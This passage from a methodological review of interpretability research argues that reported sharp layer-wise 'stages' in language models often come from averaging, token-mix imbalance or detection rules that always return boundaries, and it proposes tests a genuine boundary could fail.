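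Comparing a step with a ramp for each token would be a fairer test, but it may still be inconclusive. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* made this comparison on single trials of a brain signal whose average rises gradually. About half the trials fitted a ramp best and the other half fitted a step, so the researchers needed other evidence to favour ramps.

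### Blank spaces that look like mathematical reasoning

Averages can also mislead when researchers compare two kinds of text. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a common experiment that perturbs a model's early or late layers and compares the damage on two collections of text. Early layers can seem to specialise in maths, even if they don't, when the damage on maths exceeds the damage on ordinary prose by more for early layers than for late ones.

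They used GSM8K, the school-level maths problems, and Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia articles, with 300 sequences from each. In either the first or the last third of the layers, they moved every state a fifth of the way towards the average state at the same layer and position. The damage to accuracy is

D = accuracy of the normal model − accuracy of the perturbed model

and the depth effect is a difference of differences:

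[D_early(GSM8K) − D_early(Wikitext)] − [D_late(GSM8K) − D_late(Wikitext)]

A positive value would usually count as evidence that early layers specialise in maths. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues compared the model's prediction with the token three places past the visible text instead of the next token. They then calculated the same effect separately for each type of token the model had to predict.

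| Targets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 | −0.198 | −0.035 |
| Function words | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All, with Wikitext's mix of types for both | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

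The positive effect appears only for whitespace. When Li and colleagues left whitespace out, the sign reversed in all three models. The reversed values would suggest that late layers matter more for maths, so the experiment could support either conclusion depending on whether the researcher includes whitespace.

Whitespace is common in GSM8K because its solutions end with phrases such as "The answer is 9", and the tokenizer treats the space before the number as a separate token. In Qwen2.5-7B, whitespace made up 8.1 per cent of the targets in GSM8K and 2.5 per cent in Wikitext. When both collections are weighted by GSM8K's mix of target types, whitespace adds 0.042 to the effect and the other four types together subtract 0.021.

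The positive depth effect on GSM8K whitespace targets is an artifact of the perturbation. Normal models predicted only about 2 per cent of these targets correctly, because they were guessing three tokens ahead. After Li and colleagues perturbed the late layers, accuracy rose to between 79 and 95 per cent. The perturbed models predicted a single space at 70 to 91 per cent of all GSM8K positions, whatever the target, so they were right whenever the target was a space. On Wikitext, they defaulted to a comma or "and". Because accuracy on GSM8K whitespace rose, the damage from late layers was strongly negative there, which made the depth effect positive even though the early layers had done nothing special.

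How much of the effect comes from the different mix of tokens depends on how the token types are weighted. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference in mix accounts for about 0.006 of the 0.025 if each type is weighted by its damage on Wikitext, but about 0.037 if each is weighted by its damage on GSM8K. Both calculations are valid, so the table of separate types is more useful than any one corrected total.

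The whitespace effect was otherwise robust. It was positive in every quarter of the sequences, and both inside the final answer phrase and at least 17 tokens away from it. It also appeared when Li and colleagues replaced top-1 accuracy with the gap between the right token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, so the threshold in top-1 accuracy didn't create it.

However, predicting three tokens ahead is unusual, and few claims about depth depend on it. When Li and colleagues scored ordinary next-token predictions and blended in states from other texts instead of the average, the whitespace effect was close to zero. A small positive effect remained for content words, between 0.009 and 0.015 in five models. It arose from another difference between the collections, which is that the normal models already predicted more of the content words in GSM8K.

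A perturbation can destroy a correct prediction only where the model normally makes one, so the loss in accuracy depends on normal accuracy. Suppose that, on any text, perturbing early layers destroys 30 per cent of correct predictions and perturbing late layers destroys 10 per cent. If normal accuracy is 50 per cent on maths, the losses are 15 and 5 points, a difference of 10. If it is 40 per cent on prose, the losses are 12 and 4 points, a difference of 8. The depth effect, which is the gap between these differences, is then +2 points even though the layers treat both texts alike. When Li and colleagues separated words that the normal model got right from those it got wrong, and gave both collections the same proportions of each, the content-word effect shrank to between −0.003 and +0.003.

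### Checking the risk before running a model

Li and colleagues also designed a screen that needs only the tokenizer. It compares two collections by their share of whitespace targets, average number of characters per token and mix of token types. A pair counts as high risk if the whitespace shares differ by at least 4.5 percentage points, the first collection's tokens are at least half a character shorter on average, and the mixes differ enough. It counts as low risk if the first two differences are both small.

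Li and colleagues chose the pairs and the rule before perturbing any model on them. The screen gave testable labels to three of five new pairs, and all nine results (three pairs in three models) fell in the predicted range. Leaving out whitespace reversed the depth effect in all 14 cases where it was positive among high- and medium-risk pairs, but in only 2 of 10 cases among the other pairs. However, they set the success ranges after seeing the calibration results, and they call the evaluation exploratory. The screen also checks for only one kind of imbalance, so a low-risk label doesn't rule out the content-word problem.

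### Reporting more than the mean

The most useful addition to a lens curve is the distribution of settling layers or, better, the spread of the logit gap at each layer. The four-group model and the gradual model have identical means, but their distributions at layer 6 are very different. Researchers who use a threshold should plot the result for several thresholds.

Each token type needs its own curve, because a change in the mix of types can shift the average even if no type has changed. Suppose whitespace settles at layer 4 and words at layer 10 in every text. The mean settling layer is then 8.2 for maths text with 30 per cent whitespace and 9.7 for prose with 5 per cent. A reader who saw only these means might conclude that the model processes maths at shallower depth. Weighting both texts as 5 per cent whitespace and 95 per cent words gives a mean of 9.7 for each.

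Real token types do differ in depth. Gupta and colleagues found that, on average, a model predicts function words such as "the" correctly at the earliest depths, though their lens may exaggerate the difference. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studied models that apply the same layers repeatedly and let each token leave the loop at its own depth. Whitespace left earliest on two datasets, but the order of the other types changed. Numerals stayed longest on simple children's stories, while words stayed longest on educational web text, with a mean depth of 4.25 compared with 3.81 for numerals. Correcting for token type with fixed depths taken from another dataset would therefore be unreliable.

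Different token positions are also worth plotting separately. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and colleagues' whitespace effect was 0.35 in the first quarter of the sequences and 0.79 in the third quarter. They controlled for this by giving GSM8K the same distribution of positions as Wikitext, which left an effect of 0.63. The first token of a text even more clearly needs its own curve, because it has massive activations.

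Matching the mix corrects only for the categories the researcher has thought of. Li and colleagues treated content words as one category in both collections, but the model already predicted more of them in one collection than in the other. They recommend logging the target token next to each right or wrong prediction, so that anyone can regroup the results later without rerunning the model.

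## What evidence would show a sharp boundary?

A boundary is sharp if the change takes only a few layers, if a step fits it better than a smooth curve, and if it reappears with a different readout, in single tokens, and in separately trained models. Few published boundaries have all of this evidence. Many come from automatic detectors that return a boundary for almost any curve, including smooth ones. By these standards, the mid-depth start of prediction ensembling is a broad trend, with little evidence that it is sharp.

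### A rule that always finds seven transitions

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, looked for "reasoning transitions" in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer model for maths problems. They averaged the norms of the token states at each layer and calculated how much this average changed from one layer to the next. They counted a layer as a transition if its change was at or above the 75th percentile of all the changes.

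A 28-layer model has 27 changes between neighbouring layers. The rule counts those that reach the 75th percentile as transitions, so it returns seven on every text, barring ties. Sahoo and colleagues found an average of 7.00 transitions both when the model answered directly and when they told it to think step by step, although its accuracy rose from 58.5 to 68.5 per cent. They take the matching internal measurements as evidence that step-by-step prompting doesn't make the computation deeper, but the equal counts follow from the rule.

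Sahoo and colleagues' score for reasoning depth has the same problem. It has three components. The number of transitions divided by the number of layers is always 0.25, and the share of layers whose average norm is above the median is always 0.5, so only the spread of the norms can vary. More than 90 per cent of responses got nearly the same score, which they interpret as uniform computational depth.

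The rule does leave open where the transitions fall. All seven fell in layers 20 to 28, where the norms grew fastest. But steady growth of 4.5 per cent per layer, as in most of GPT-2 XL, would also put the largest changes in the last quarter of the model. If every layer added an equally large perpendicular update, the largest changes would come in the first quarter. The location therefore depends on how the norm grows and is weak evidence about reasoning. When Sahoo and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, using only 50 problems, the noise did the most damage in layers 6 to 9 and 13, where the rule had found no transitions.

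### Two breakpoints in any hump

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models into three phases. They trained a tuned lens for every layer and found which directions in the state each lens's correction responds to most strongly. They measured how similar these directions were in neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Across the layers, the similarity rose, stayed nearly level and then fell.

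To locate the phases, they smoothed this curve, cut it at the middle layer and drew a straight line between the two ends of each half. The breakpoint in each half is the layer where the curve is farthest from the line. Some layer is always the farthest, so the rule gives every model two breakpoints and therefore exactly three phases. It also can't put a breakpoint at the middle layer, where both lines touch the curve.

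A smooth hump shows what this rule does when there is nothing to find. Let u be the distance from the middle of the model, running from 1 at either end to 0 at the middle, and let the similarity be 1 − u³. The straight line in each half is 1 − u, so the gap between curve and line is

u − u³

This is largest where 3u² = 1, at u = ±0.58, or 21 and 79 per cent of the depth. The table compares the resulting phases with those of the eight models.

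| Similarity curve | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − u² | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 − u³ | 21.1% | 57.7% | 21.1% |
| 1 − u⁴ | 18.5% | 63.0% | 18.5% |
| Average of the eight models | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |

None of the three invented curves has a corner or a jump, yet their phases are about as wide as the real ones. Lombardo and colleagues also fitted four families of standard curves to their data, and these explained at least 90 per cent of the variation in most models and never less than 75 per cent. The researchers take the good fit as support for a rise, a plateau and a descent, but it also means that a single smooth hump describes the data well without breakpoints.

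As a robustness check, Lombardo and colleagues varied the number of directions from 1 to 50 per cent of the state's dimensions. The breakpoints usually moved by only one to three layers, so their location depends little on that choice. The check doesn't support their further conclusion that the phases aren't artefacts of the detection method, because every repeat used the same cut at the middle and the same farthest-point rule.

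Their comparison across model sizes is better evidence that the phases are more than a stretched hump. If the hump stretched with the model, each outer phase would gain about 0.2 layers for every layer added. In the Qwen2.5 models, the last phase stayed the same length and the first gained only 0.11 layers per added layer. In the OLMo2 models, the last phase also gained 0.11, but the first gained 0.26, at least as much as stretching would predict. These results give some support for a last phase of nearly constant length in both families, but for a first phase of nearly constant length only in Qwen2.5.

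In all eight models, the share of tokens for which the tuned lens's top prediction matched the model's final prediction rose continuously through all three phases, with no breakpoints.

### Regions that cover the whole depth

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) measures how well the states of 35 models separate texts that express each of seven concepts, such as credibility, from texts that don't. The separation at a layer is the distance between the two groups' average states, divided by the spread within the groups. A detector finds the peaks in each curve of separation across layers and puts a boundary at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. The first region starts at the first layer and the last ends at the final layer, so the regions always cover the entire depth.

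Unlike the farthest-point rule, this detector can return a single region with no internal boundary, as it did for the concept of causation across all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. But a very shallow dip is enough to create a boundary, because the detector merges two regions only if the depth of the valley between them is less than 3 per cent of the highest peak. It found an average of 2.2 regions per concept-model pair.

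The first version of the paper, from May 2026, described the change at these low points as a phase transition, an abrupt switch between two ways of encoding a concept. If that were right, the direction that separates the two groups of texts should turn sharply at the same layers. In a later check, the low points and the turns coincided no more often than in a baseline with shuffled positions, and Henry withdrew the claim in August.

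Two other results changed with the details of the measurement. After Henry rebuilt the data with the full 250 pairs of texts per concept, the main peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45. Henry had also reported that concepts emerge in a consistent order across models. In the new version, the median rank correlation with the common order is 0.05 when each concept's main region is defined as the one with the highest overall score, and 0.43 when it is defined as the one with the tallest peak.

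In a companion study, removing the separating direction caused damage above a set threshold in 98 per cent of even the weakest regions, compared with 28 per cent of layers far from any peak. This seems to support the regions, but Henry points out that the test is partly circular, because it removes the direction that defines the separation and then measures the loss of separation. A small test of the models' predictions found no difference between peaks and matched controls.

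### A stable location without a sharp change

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a "phase transition" behind hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They studied the 42-layer model Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. At each layer, they measured the squared distance between an answer's features and the average features of true answers. They called this distance "energy" and compared its average for false and true answers.

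Their rule starts the transition at the first layer from which the energy gap rises three times in a row, and ends it at the layer where the gap is largest. A largest gap always exists, and if the gap were equally likely to rise or fall at each layer, three consecutive rises would occur somewhere in the 41 steps about 96 per cent of the time.

The detected zone runs from layer 23 to layer 35, and the gap grows 20.7-fold across it. That averages only 29 per cent per layer over twelve steps, so the increase doesn't require an unusually large jump at any one layer. At that steady rate, the gap would take about seven layers to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its total rise. Some of the increase may come from larger activations, since a squared distance grows 20-fold if every feature value grows 4.5-fold.

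To test the zone's location, Chen and colleagues tried 42 settings of the rule, and 30 returned exactly the same zone. They also drew 1,000 random samples of the answers, and layers 25 to 35 belonged to the zone every time. These checks establish that the rise reliably starts around layer 23 in this model, but not how steep it is, because a slow ramp would pass them as easily as a jump.

They also report a large difference between the average gap in layers 0 to 22 and the average gap in the zone, but any rising curve would show a difference if a researcher split it where the rise begins.

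### Tests that a boundary could fail

A researcher who reports a boundary should also report its width. One way is to count the layers over which the measurement goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its total change, and to give that count as a share of the model's depth too. If the width is a large part of the depth, or the curve never levels off before or after the change, the curve shows a trend, and any single layer chosen as the boundary is arbitrary.

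The next step is to compare a curve that has a jump or a corner with a smooth curve that has about as many adjustable parameters, on data not used to fit either curve. New texts are a weak test because averages over a million tokens barely differ between two sets of texts, so a curve that overfits one model's layers will do well on both. A stronger test is to predict layers left out of the fit, or the curve of a separately trained copy of the model. If the smooth curve predicts just as well, the comparison gives no evidence for a sharp boundary.

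Researchers can test a boundary detector by running the complete procedure on a null model, which has no learned stages. This could be a model with random weights or a simulation in which every layer adds an equal, perpendicular update. A real boundary should stand out from the boundaries that the detector finds in the null model. The number of transitions found by the 75th-percentile rule can't show this difference, because the rule finds seven in any 28-layer model.

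Checking a boundary with a second readout helps only if that readout doesn't share the first one's suspected flaw. The logit lens and the tuned lens both use the model's unembedding, so patching states between runs is a more independent check than comparing the two lenses. The readouts must also measure the same event. A probe may detect a word's meaning many layers before a lens finds the next token without the two results conflicting. But if two readouts of the same event put the boundary at different depths, at least one of those boundaries reflects the readout.

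Averaging across tokens can hide sharp changes, so each token needs its own curve. For each token, the researcher can plot the gap between the logits of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer across layers, then record where the gap changes and how quickly. The claim that the model has a sharp boundary fails if the gap changes gradually for each token, or if it changes sharply but at widely different layers for different tokens. The second result would show boundaries in individual predictions but not one shared across the model.

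An intervention is most informative if the researcher predicts beforehand how the boundary will move. In the softmax example, where the right token's logit rises by 1 per layer and its 50,000 rivals stay at 0, its probability passes 50 per cent between layers 10 and 11. Skipping three earlier layers should delay this by three layers. If layer 11 instead writes the whole answer, skipping three earlier layers should leave the change at layer 11, and removing layer 11 should abolish it. A boundary that moves when earlier layers are skipped therefore probably comes from gradual accumulation. As in any ablation, the removed outputs need a realistic replacement.

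The last check is to repeat the measurement on copies of the model trained from different random seeds, which shows whether the boundary's location is typical or an accident of one training run. In image networks, the location of the blocks depended on the training run. Comparing models of different depths helps show whether the boundary is sharp. If a change takes 3 layers in a 12-layer model and 12 layers in a 48-layer one, it takes up a quarter of the depth in both and is gradual. If it takes 3 layers in both, the larger model has a sharp boundary.

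### A grammar with a known answer

There is no ground truth for where a language model's stages are. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, created one by training small transformers on an artificial language. A sentence begins as one of eight symbols. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the next level, so three levels of expansion produce a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The model is given every token except the last, which it has to predict.

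Since the rules are known, Parley could calculate the best possible loss for a predictor that knows only the lowest level of rules, the lowest two, or all three. Guessing uniformly among eight tokens gives a loss of 3 bits. If every symbol expands into exactly three symbols, the last two visible tokens leave about two candidates, so the loss falls to about 1 bit. The higher levels rule out more candidates.

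In a three-layer model trained only on sentences with this fixed structure, a linear probe on the last position could make the best one-, two- and three-level predictions after layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so each layer corresponds to one level of the grammar. These stages are about as clean as a transformer's could be, but they are a weak test of sharpness because any change in a three-layer model must take between one and three layers.

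Parley then let symbols expand into two or three parts with equal probability, which allows 1,872 sentence structures. The best method, the inside-outside algorithm, first works upwards from the tokens to find which symbols could have produced each stretch of the sentence. It then works downwards, using the rest of the sentence to rule out wrong candidates. Three-layer models never learned to do this fully. In models with 6 and 12 layers, probes could identify the most abstract symbol tested by the middle layer, and the prediction of the missing token gradually improved through the second half.

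The kind of work appears to change halfway, in line with the algorithm, but the prediction improves gradually after that. The sharp and gradual results come from different tasks as well as different depths, so a 12-layer model trained on the fixed structure would be a useful comparison. Parley's evidence also comes only from probes, which can't show that the model uses the symbols where they become readable.

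The three-layer model can still be used to test the measuring tools, because a working tool should find a new stage at every layer.

| Tool | Likely result on the three-layer model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the missing token | All three stages | Parley's experiment |
| Tuned lens | Probably all three stages | Its best guess is the average final prediction over inputs that look alike at that layer, which is close to the best prediction from the information there |
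| Logit lens | Uncertain | Training fits the unembedding only to the output of layer 3 |
| 75th-percentile rule | One transition | Of the two changes between three layers, the larger always qualifies |
| Farthest-point rule | No usable breakpoints | Each half of the curve is too short |
| Concept regions | One region, if the separation rises and then levels off | No valley divides the curve |

The farthest-point rule does little better on the six-layer model. The model's curve has five points, so each half has three, counting the middle point in both. The line for each half runs through its two end points, which leaves only the point between them as a possible result. That is point 2 in the first half and point 4 in the second. The rule would return the same answer for any six-layer model and miss the change in the middle.

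### Testing the start of prediction ensembling

Lad and colleagues put the start of prediction ensembling around the middle of the model but call their boundaries approximate, so finding no sharp boundary wouldn't refute them. It would count against later papers that describe sharp changes between stages.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change takes only a few layers | Failed | KL falls steadily from about the middle to the last layer |
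| Step beats smooth curve on new data | Not run | A rough comparison on GPT-2 small favours the smooth curve |
| Change stands out from a null model | Not run | No comparison of these curves with random-weight copies |
| Same depth with another readout | Failed | Starting points in phi-2 differ, and tuned-lens accuracy has no clear starting point in eight models |
| Same depth in single tokens | Failed | Tokens settle at widely different layers |
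| Boundary moves as predicted after an intervention | Not run | Layer deletions and swaps didn't test a predicted shift |
| Same depth with other training seeds | Not run | One trained copy of each model |
| Same relative location at other model depths | Passed | Around the middle in models with 12 to 48 layers |

The change is similarly wide when measured by accuracy, spanning most of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. In Balogh's measurements, accuracy with the tuned lens passes 10 per cent of its total rise in layer 0 and 90 per cent in layer 10. With the logit lens, the same part of the rise happens over layers 3 to 11.

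The table roughly compares fits to the tuned lens's gains in layers 1 to 11, taken from the same measurements. The best fit with three constant levels puts the boundaries before layers 5 and 10 and has a total squared error of 6.1. A bell curve centred near layer 8 fits better, with a total of about 4.2, even though it has four adjustable numbers instead of five. Eleven points from one model, with no new data, can't settle the question, but the gains can be described without a phase boundary.

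The two readouts disagree in phi-2 partly because one tracks entropy and the other tracks accuracy on exam questions. In the eight models Lombardo and colleagues studied, the tuned lens's accuracy rose through the middle layers without an obvious starting point. Their breakpoints don't help, because the rule for choosing them excludes the middle layer. The result for single tokens also depends on lenses, and it describes where predictions settle. Nobody has measured where each token's logit gap starts to widen.

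The best evidence for a sharp change at mid-depth comes from two other measurements: Lad and colleagues' layer swaps in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, and the sign change in the update cosine of Llama 3.1 70B.

To test whether the change that the swaps revealed in GPT-2 XL depends on particular layers, an experimenter could skip six layers in the first half of the model and repeat the swaps. If the layers around the midpoint do a different kind of work because of their own weights, the change should stay at the same layers. If the change depends on how much processing has already happened, it should come about six layers later.
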